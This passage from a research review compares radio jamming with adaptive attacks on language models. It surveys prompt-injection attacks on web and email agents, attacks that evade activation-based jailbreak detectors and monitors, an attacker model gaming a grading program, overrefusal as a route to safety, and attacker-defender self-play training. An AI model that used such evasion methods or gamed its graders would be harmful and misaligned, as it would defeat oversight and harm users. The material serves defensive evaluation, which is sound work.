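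In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Among the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent.

Nasr and colleagues found that all 12 defences they tested failed, but they did not test "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the model decides what actions to take before it reads any untrusted material. An injected instruction can't add an action to a plan that is already fixed, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Like uniform hopping, this protection doesn't depend on predicting the attacker. But many tasks can't be planned without reading the material first.

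### Pop-ups that adapt to a web agent

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that use websites. (Neither this Zhang nor the one who led the detector study below is the radio researcher.) A pop-up on an otherwise ordinary page asks the agent to do something routine, such as sign in. The button leads to a page or file the attacker controls, but the agent's screenshot doesn't show the destination. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful action before any alarm goes off.

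The study tests three levels of attacker:

- An attacker without knowledge of the defence uses one fixed page for each scenario.
- An adaptive attacker has a description of the defence and can test up to ten versions of the page, including the original, with feedback after each.
- A transferring attacker takes pages that worked on one agent and uses them on another without any further queries.

The table shows success rates, as a share of runs, for the three defences that made a clear difference against the fixed pages. Both kinds of agent see a screenshot, and one also sees a list of the page's buttons and links. The averages cover all 11 defences for the agent with the list and all 10 for the agent without it.

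| Defence | With list, fixed attack | With list, adaptive attack | Screenshot only, fixed attack | Screenshot only, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of caution in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Adaptation added only 11 to 14 percentage points on average to reach the averages of about 92 percent, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. Those pages succeeded against undefended agents about 90 percent of the time, and three of the detectors never raised an alarm.

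SnapGuard shows the effect of adaptation much more clearly. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which the plain borders of many test pages happened to trigger. Fixed attacks' low success rate therefore depended on how those pages were designed. An attacker who could change the page's appearance removed most of the protection within ten tries.

Pages that had succeeded against the original agent also worked on two others behind the same defences, in 84 to 95 percent of runs on average. An attacker may be able to practise on one agent and then attack another without querying it first. But these averages don't measure how much the adaptation contributed, because the pages might have worked on those agents before they were adapted.

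Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained one detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages. The attack's success rate fell from 87.0 percent to zero for the agent with the list, and from 91.5 percent to zero for the other. The starting figures are WARD-2B's results against the fixed pages, so the researchers appear to have tested the retrained detector on those same pages and not with a new adaptive search. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 77 and 39 percent of harmless pop-ups, up from about 1 percent, so it may have learned to recognise pop-ups in general.

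### Detectors that watch the model's internal activity

Some jailbreak detectors examine the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attacked four of these and proposed a fifth, called MTK. Their attacker has full access to both the model and the detector and adjusts the prompt to minimise

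(1 − λ) × (loss for failing to make the model comply) + λ × (loss for looking suspicious to the detector)

A small weight on the detector term was enough (λ was 0.05 or 0.1). The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on about 5 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives the share of attack prompts each detector caught. The ordinary attack is the same method without the detector term, and was apparently tested on Llama 2.

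| Detector | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack, Llama 2 | Adaptive attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK (proposed) | 95% | 76% | 85% |

At every layer of the model, MTK ranks 800 harmless and 800 harmful stored prompts by how close they are to a new prompt, and records how highly the nearest harmless ones rank. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts through all the layers, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones. MTK flags prompts that follow this unusual path.

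MTK held up far better than the other detectors, though the abstract gives only its 85 percent detection rate on Vicuna, not the 76 percent on Llama 2. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 17 percent of adaptive attacks on Llama 2 both made the model comply and escaped MTK. They multiplied the compliance rate by the escape rate, which assumes that prompts that work are no harder to catch than prompts that don't. The true figure could be as high as 24 percent if every prompt that escaped also worked.

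The attack on MTK may also have been weaker than the attacks on the other detectors. A ranking usually stays the same when the model's internal numbers change slightly, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The researchers instead used the gradient of a substitute based on distances. In this respect, MTK is uncomfortably similar to the image defences that hid their gradients. A search that needs only the detector's score would better test whether MTK is robust or just hard to attack with gradients.

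### More attempts and better attackers

Recent commercial models resist static attacks very well. AI4I (2026), a research institute, tested two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests. Disguises such as codes, ciphers and role-play worked in at most 0.2 percent of about 50,000 attempts per model. But adaptive search succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5 percent of the requests, usually within one or two revisions.

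These two rates have different denominators, but the gap remains after a rough conversion. At most about 100 of the static attempts succeeded, and even if each involved a different request, they would cover only 1.3 percent of the requests.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed developer figures on prompt injection, showing how attack success grows with the number of attempts. The table combines figures from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 with older results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat. The tests differ, so the rows don't measure progress from one model to the next.

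| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | – | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 5, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Fable 5.1, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% after 15 |

The later columns can't be calculated from the first. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time. The actual figure was 63 percent, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Success rates also vary by setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but with a graphical interface the attacker usually succeeded by the 200th attempt, and did so 57.1 percent of the time even with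 extra safeguards.

The security firm Gray Swan built the 2026 benchmark with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It uses 1,804 attacks that people submitted to public competitions and that worked on several models. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors hadn't targeted. The attacks are therefore static for the models in the results, although people originally adapted them to other models.

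Anthropic also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains and tests on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These results are for models with extended thinking and without the additional safeguards against prompt injection.

| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that worked | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that worked | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
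|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose 34-fold because the attacker improved. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but was the most vulnerable of the four models against the stronger one. The earlier attacker may have done so badly partly because it had trained only against older Claude models.

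Additional safeguards that scan incoming material reduced the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 to 18.21 percent of attempts, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once. The Fable 5.1 figures partly reflect the older Opus 4.8, because a separate safety filter sent that model about 64 percent of Fable 5.1's requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack went through it. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), so these figures do not cover the company's newest model.

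OpenAI reports a similar gap between results on common robustness tests and results against a trained attacker. Its latest models had already reached the ceiling on the common tests, while its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks.

### What a frozen defence can reveal

In nearly all these tests, the defence stays fixed while the attacker searches, much as when a new jammer is trained against a finished radio. In both cases, the damage measured is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

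An attack success rate isn't quite a measure of exploitability, however, because nobody has worked out the best result a language model's defender could guarantee. That result would also depend on how much usefulness the defender was willing to give up, since a model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken. A 95 percent success rate shows that the worst case is bad, but not how much a better defence could improve it.

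Tests against a frozen defence also do not show what happens when the defender responds. A developer can block an attack after discovering it or retrain the model, and the attacker then has to find another. Measuring how long that would take, and whether attacks would get harder to find, requires experiments in which both sides update.

### Are these attackers realistic?

Anthropic calls the threat model in its adaptive coding and computer-use tests deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target is set up, and repeated failures make them easier to detect. The detector study is even more permissive because the attacker has the model's weights, which an outsider attacking a commercial model wouldn't have.

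Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the system and has plenty of computing power. They want to know whether a defence works, and they leave the question of how much effort it takes to break to later research. Cryptography also relies on attackers having limited computing power, but it requires attacks to be far beyond current technology. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't meet that standard.

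Their results also suggest that the attacker often needs much less than that. In the combinations of model and defence they searched, the median successful attack took between 13 and 110 queries, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The web-agent attacker had at most ten tries. Anthropic points out that the same malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes, so a prompt injection that rarely works can still succeed in some of them.

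The objection is stronger when the defender can detect failed attempts and shut the attacker out. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker caught with probability d. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If the defender has a 10 percent chance of catching each failed attempt, an attacker whose attempts work 0.1 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding before being caught. If the attempts work 57 percent of the time, that chance is 93 percent. Monitoring can therefore make a fairly robust model much safer, but it can't make a weak one safe. It also helps only if the defender can see the failures, and an attacker can make most of them while practising on another agent.

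## Training attackers and defenders of language models together

Several research groups now train both the attacker and the defender. The attacker model writes a prompt, the defender model replies, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that succeeded, and the defender more likely to give replies like those that were safe and useful.

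### One round of the game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built such a system, called Self-RedTeam. (This is not the Liu who led the radar study.) One model acts as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it receives a plain request from a set of 26,000, half harmful and half harmless. It disguises the harmful requests and makes the harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it replies to the rewritten prompt. The model reasons before it writes in both roles, and neither role has access to the other's reasoning.

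The judge decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains or loses h points depending on whether its reply was harmful, and r points depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer.

| Rewritten prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | h + r |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | h − r |
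| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −h − r |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | h + r |
| Harmless | Refuses | h − r |

The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. If half the prompts are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages h points, while one that always chooses correctly averages h + r. If every prompt were harmful, refusing everything would earn the top score.

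Liu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of the game, in which the judge gives each reply a single score and a refusal scores zero. The defender can always score zero by refusing everything, so at a Nash equilibrium no prompt can push its score below zero. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the defender's replies are safe.

The guarantee depends on the judge being right and on the two learners reaching an equilibrium in training, which they often fail to do. It also does little to ensure that the defender is useful. Suppose refusal is the best possible reply to one particular request. An attacker that always sends this request and a defender that refuses everything then form an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing.

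### Where the game stops being zero-sum

The full version of Self-RedTeam adds rewards that don't cancel out between attacker and defender. The attacker earns points for preserving the intent of the original request, and both roles earn points for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer.

The game also doesn't reward much of what makes a model useful. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters on the game alone, its win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions fell from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. Mixing in ordinary training on good replies raised the win rate to 38.1 percent but lost some of the safety gain. Disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 74.2 percent of the time against the original model, 27.2 percent after training on the game alone, and 37.2 percent after the mixed training.

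Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the core of the game shouldn't be zero-sum either. If the attacker wins whenever the defender replies badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is much easier than getting a harmful answer. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker scores well if the defender treats a request as the wrong kind, either by complying with a harmful one or by deflecting a harmless one. Gibberish does neither, so it doesn't help either side. On harmful requests, the defender should offer safe information on a related subject, which Self-RedTeam's refusal score would penalise.

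AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Conversely, the standard Llama model refused to write attacks, so they had to use a version with its safety training removed.

Training penalizes both sides for drifting too far from their original models, and with this penalty the game has exactly one equilibrium. The defender sees each prompt before replying, so it can choose the best reply however often the attacker sends that prompt. A radio, by contrast, has to choose its channel before it knows where the jammer is. But the proof assumes that the best reply can depend on whether the original request was harmful, and the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same words could have come from either kind of request, the defender has to partly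 guess, because the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses those words for each.

Either side can also benefit from the judge's mistakes. AdvGame's judge picks the better of two replies, because language models do this more reliably than they assign scores. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score replies one at a time, the training curves looked better but the final defender was easier to attack.

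*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model at OpenAI that exploited a checking program. The defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted that reply as a violation. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender, using labels that a panel of evaluators chooses by majority vote.

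### How much a learning attacker adds

Paulus and colleagues tested their trained defender against three attack methods that they had not used to train it. PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine readable prompts, while GCG uses gradients to find text that need not be readable. The table shows each attack's success rate on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. All three defenders started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

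| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten attempts | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

Against the AdvGame defender, PAIR and TAP did slightly worse than the attacker it had trained with, so there is little sign that the defender had learned to resist only that attacker. GCG did much better, which is unsurprising because the drift penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker writing natural language, so the defender never trained against anything else.

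Some of AdvGame's safety came from refusing more requests. The Llama version complied with 69.9 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 98.8 percent for the original model. The Qwen version's compliance fell less, from 100 to 94.4 percent.

Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and retrained the Qwen defender to see which parts mattered. They measured attack success rates on fixed sets of prompts, including DAN, a collection of jailbreaks found online.

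| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The last row concerns the running average of each model's weights, which smooths out recent changes. In the full method, the averaged models generate the prompts and replies used for training. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes and training becomes unstable.

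Letting the attacker learn helped, but much less than the choice of judge or the averaging did. Most of the improvement over the original model remained when the attacker had learned only to produce rewrites in the right format. Tests on fixed prompts may underestimate the value of a learning attacker, though, since its main purpose is to prepare the defender for attacks that adapt.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one defender on a fixed set of attacks and another through self-play, and gave both the extra training on good replies. Self-play reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 50.5 to 37.2 percent but made no real difference on DAN (10.4 against 10.6 percent). Without the extra training, self-play took 44 to 48 percent longer than training on fixed attacks, but with it the two methods took about the same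 time.

The researchers also tested self-play defenders against adaptive attacks, this time comparing them only with the original models. On the same Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76 to 66 percent. Each round of Self-RedTeam consists of one prompt and one reply, so its defender was not trained against attacks that span several turns.

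These tests use attackers of other designs, which most jamming studies don't. But PAIR, TAP and GCG ran with default settings, and stronger searches have broken many defences that withstood weaker ones. The main results of the two papers also don't include tests of the finished defender against a new attacker trained against it by reinforcement learning, or against attackers saved earlier in training. The second test would show whether old attacks had started to work again.

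### Keeping attacks varied

An attacker that trains against a fixed defender gains nothing from using more than one method once it finds one that works. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained only the attacker. They had GPT-4o sort its attacks into 35 known tactics, and 86.3 percent of them used the same tactic. Even when the attacker started from very different requests, it kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns.

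With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30 percent of the attacks. The effective number of tactics, a measure that gives less weight to rarely used ones, more than doubled from 1.9 to 4.6, but this was still a small part of the list. Self-play without the private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all.

In Wallace and colleagues' early experiments, attackers trained with a single learning defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training with many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness. In one run, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten each defender on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to adapt its methods to its target. Wallace and colleagues don't give an overall measure of how varied the attacks were, so their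 results are hard to compare with Liu and colleagues'.

Using a population isn't new. Paulus and colleagues credit Ma and colleagues with evolving varied groups of attacking models over many rounds, and Wallace and colleagues describe their own work as a much larger version of such approaches. But a large population may not be a varied one. The 80 jammers, for example, would all learn to block the same channel. Wallace and colleagues' defenders were useful because they had different weaknesses.

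The two sides also need to be fairly well matched. If the defender blocks every attack, the attacker gets no successes to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) deals with this by training the attacker on its own before the two start learning together.

### Google's training of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loop that Google DeepMind used between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. Developers attacked one version of the model and used the successful attacks to train the next. The attacks were injections placed in an email or calendar entry, designed to make Gemini send out private information from the earlier conversation, such as a passport number.

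Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks to find successful injections. TAP and an actor-critic attack refine readable instructions, while beam search adds random text and keeps any that raises the chance of success. Another model then expanded these injections into thousands of new ones in different styles and settings. For each one, the researchers produced a reply that ignored the injection and carried out the user's request. They fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

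To test the new model, they first reused injections designed for Gemini 2.0, in 1,799 prompts involving tools left out of the training. The success rate was 92 percent on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. They then reran the three attacks from the beginning against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best injection from each attack stole a passport number in test conversations. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar.

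| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47 percent, but their figures show that they mean percentage points. The average also doesn't show the most important result, which is that TAP succeeded almost as often as before when the attack moved to a tool that wasn't in the training. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

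The training may have had more effect than the comparison suggests. Gemini 2.5 is more capable than its predecessor, and Shi and colleagues found that models are sometimes easier to attack when they follow instructions better. They think this partly explains why the improvement against attacks in natural language was smaller.

In the calendar test, a simple prompt warning against revealing private information reduced the attack's success far more than the training did. The warning cut TAP's success rate to 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0, and combining it with Gemini 2.5's training cut the rate to 6.2 percent. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

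This is one of the better tests of a trained defender, since each attack started again against the new model. But the same three attacks had supplied the training data. Nasr and colleagues later used a search of a different design against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, and it succeeded in every scenario they tried.

Shi and colleagues aimed for variety when they built the training set, but their main results don't measure it. Their tests of other defences on Gemini 2.0 suggest a reason to keep old attacks. In 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, injections designed for the undefended model worked better than ones designed for the defended model. In those cases, the defence had apparently made effective injections harder to find without removing the weakness.

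Google has continued the programme. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a faster loop for the agent in the Atlas browser, which can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that practises in a simulator. The attacker proposes an injection, the simulator shows how the agent would reason and act in response, and the attacker revises the injection several times before submitting a final version. Outside attackers can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

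In one simulated attack, a malicious email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that beat its current versions, and released it to all Atlas users. The company also used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

OpenAI's account gives very little evidence of how well this worked. It gives no success rates from before or after the update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that its human testers hadn't, but it doesn't measure how varied those strategies were. It also doesn't report testing the new agent against older attacks or a newly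 trained attacker.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI published much more about the successor to this work, GPT-Red, in July 2026. In its main training, GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool result, or a small number of unprotected files, that the defender will read while doing a task. It can test attacks on the defender before submitting a final one. An attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well just by stopping work.

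GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained with a collection of defenders, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and people in 13 percent, according to OpenAI figures in InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). Part of the difference came from being able to practise on the defender, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it could not practise and much better when it could.

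The researchers also checked whether learning was cycling, with the two sides returning to old strategies instead of improving. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate rose and fell as the defender learned to block one strategy and the attacker found another. That pattern could mean either progress or cycling, so they tested attackers and defenders saved at different stages against each other. Later attackers were almost always better at beating every defender, which is good evidence that the attacker wasn't forgetting what it had learned. It doesn't rule out the return of individual attacks, because an overall success rate can fall while a few old attacks start working again.

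OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, as it had done with earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 did better than its predecessors in every robustness test that Wallace and colleagues ran. In one test, where the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent.

The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all the coding tasks that use tools out of training and used them for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50 and 89 percent of attacks in these tests, so it was far from secure against the hardest ones. It resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success, but those attacks were fixed in advance.

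In the most demanding test, GPT-Red practised on GPT-5.6 and adapted its attacks, in competition scenarios that neither model had trained on. Fewer than 4 percent of its attempts succeeded, even without the additional safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. But GPT-Red had supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's typical attacks as well as prompt injection in general.

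Wallace and colleagues don't describe training a new attacker from scratch against GPT-5.6 or training GPT-Red further against it. Either could give a very different result, as Gray Swan's stronger attacker did against Claude Opus 5.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to look for jailbreaks that work across many requests. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests it again. In September 2026, it disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm as simulated agents copied them into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI is responding by training future models to resist them.

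## What the radio results imply for red-teaming and where the comparison fails

Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved defenders, but they don't describe training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. Each test can miss failures that the other would find. The radio results suggest which tests a developer needs, but some of the reasoning behind them doesn't apply to language models.

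### What a test needs to include

A defence can overfit to the attackers it trained against, so testers need attackers that were kept out of training. A copy of a training attacker with a new random seed is too similar, so it is better to withhold a whole method of attack or a whole tool, as Google did with Gemini's calendar. Once the developers have fixed the weaknesses that a withheld attacker found, that attacker is in effect part of the training set, and the next test needs a new one.

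Testing a system against a withheld attacker that never studied its defence reveals little about how exploitable the system is. To estimate exploitability, testers have to freeze the system and train a new attacker against it. They should report how many queries and how much computing power the attacker used, how many times they repeated its training, and whether its success rate was still rising when they stopped. New attackers beat the defended versions of KataGo after the old ones had stopped winning, so results against old attackers can't replace this test.

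To catch cycling, testers should replay old attacks after every update to the system. It also helps to save the attackers that produced them. An old prompt may fail only because the model has learned to recognise its wording, and the attacker that wrote it might find a working variant within a few tries.

The last requirement is to report how often each side may update. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the radio did worse as the jammer updated more often, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the update schedule. For an AI system, a useful figure is the number of attempts an attacker gets between updates to the defence. Testing a frozen model assumes that the developer never responds, while patching the model after every successful attack assumes that the developer notices each one and fixes the flaw at once. Most real services are somewhere in between.

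### A defence that forgets

The numbers in the following table are invented. In February, May and August, a company trains a new defence against the latest attacker. The April attacker trains against the February defence, and the July attacker trains against the May defence. Each cell gives the share of attack attempts that succeed.

| | January attacker | April attacker | July attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
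| **February defence** | 5% | 70% | 40% |
| **May defence** | 30% | 5% | 75% |
| **August defence** | 80% | 35% | 5% |

The August defence fails against the January attacker 80 percent of the time. If the company tests each defence only against the latest attacker, it misses this, because it measures a 5 percent attack success rate every time and concludes that its defences are keeping up. Replaying the January attacker in May would have given some warning, because its success rate had already risen from 5 to 30 percent.

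The highest attack success rate in each row rises from 70 to 75 to 80 percent, so by this measure the defences are getting slightly worse. These figures are lower bounds. Nobody has trained an attacker against the August defence yet, and such an attacker might succeed more than 80 percent of the time. Even if the company retrained on all three attackers and got every cell in the last row down to 5 percent, it would still need to train a new attacker against the resulting defence.

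### One percent, a hundred times

An attack that works 1 percent of the time may sound harmless. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 63 percent. The attacker passes even odds at the 69th try.

As the results for Opus 4.5 showed, real attempts may not be independent. Suppose the 1 percent figure means that the attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never works in the other 99. Trying it 100 times on one scenario is then no better than trying it once. Testers can check for this by repeating attacks on the same scenario and reporting both the share of attempts that work and the share of scenarios broken at least once.

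An attacker who learns is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure. The attacker then has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 36 tries and a 99.8 percent chance within 100.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that an attack's success rate is low. If 100 independent tries all fail, the true rate could still be nearly 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, another 100 tries would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. It takes about 3,000 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 0.1 percent, and that limit applies only to the attack tested, since a better attack could succeed much more often.

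### A short list of channels and an endless list of prompts

Jammers have few actions to choose from. The learning jammer in Zhang and colleagues' simulation has eight. Even the radio in Sagduyu and colleagues' two-channel simulation, which sets its channel, power and modulation, has 1,212 combinations. By contrast, someone attacking a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can choose from 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, the gradient attack, makes 256,000 queries to tune a string of that length, 512 in each of 500 steps.

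For a radio that chooses channels with fixed probabilities, an engineer can check every action the jammer could take and calculate the worst case exactly. Nobody can check every prompt to a language model, so testing gives only a lower bound on how badly the model could fail. Testers of language models also have more reason than radio engineers to use different kinds of attackers, including people, since any one method will explore only a tiny part of the possible prompts.

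The jammer also usually gets clearer feedback than a red-teamer does. In most simulations, it finds out in every slot whether the message got through. A language model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, and the program that grades its replies can be wrong. But real receivers can't always tell when they are being jammed, so Sagduyu and colleagues also tested a version in which the radio measures only the total power it receives.

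Adaptive tests of AI systems sometimes give the attacker unusually good feedback. In the web-agent study by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, the attacker received the defence's explanations after each try and, for SnapGuard, the values it had measured. Someone who plants a pop-up on a real website would probably learn only whether the agent clicked. The study may therefore overstate what such an attacker could do in ten tries, although an attacker with a copy of the defence could get the same feedback by running it.

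### Staying useful

The contest over radio channels is close to zero-sum, but an AI service also has to serve its ordinary users. A defence can reduce attacks by making the service worse for those users.

DeAction, one of the defences in the web-agent study, checks whether each action fits the user's task. For the agent that sees a list of the page's buttons and links, DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, half of which showed nothing more unusual than a cookie banner. The fixed attacks still usually succeeded. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained a detector on their own attack pages, and its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from a different benchmark rose from zero to more than 40 percent for both kinds of agent.

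A developer who reported only attack success would make both defences look better than they are. Testers need to run ordinary tasks alongside the attacks, with the same settings. Radios face a milder version of this problem, because hopping between frequencies takes time and power.

### Why random choice protects a radio

Uniform hopping protects a radio no matter how much the jammer has learned. A language model has no obvious equivalent. Most possible replies to a request are useless, so the model can't protect itself by choosing among them uniformly at random.

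A developer could instead choose a defence at random for each request. In the invented table, choosing among the three defences this way would hold each attacker to a success rate of 40 percent or less, well below the worst case for any single defence. This is the result one would hope for from the two-channel game.

It is much less useful here, for two reasons. First, an attacker who succeeds in 40 percent of independent tries has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five. Second, the radio's guarantee holds because the engineer's list of channels is complete, whereas the table leaves out attackers that nobody has trained yet, and one of them might beat all three defences.

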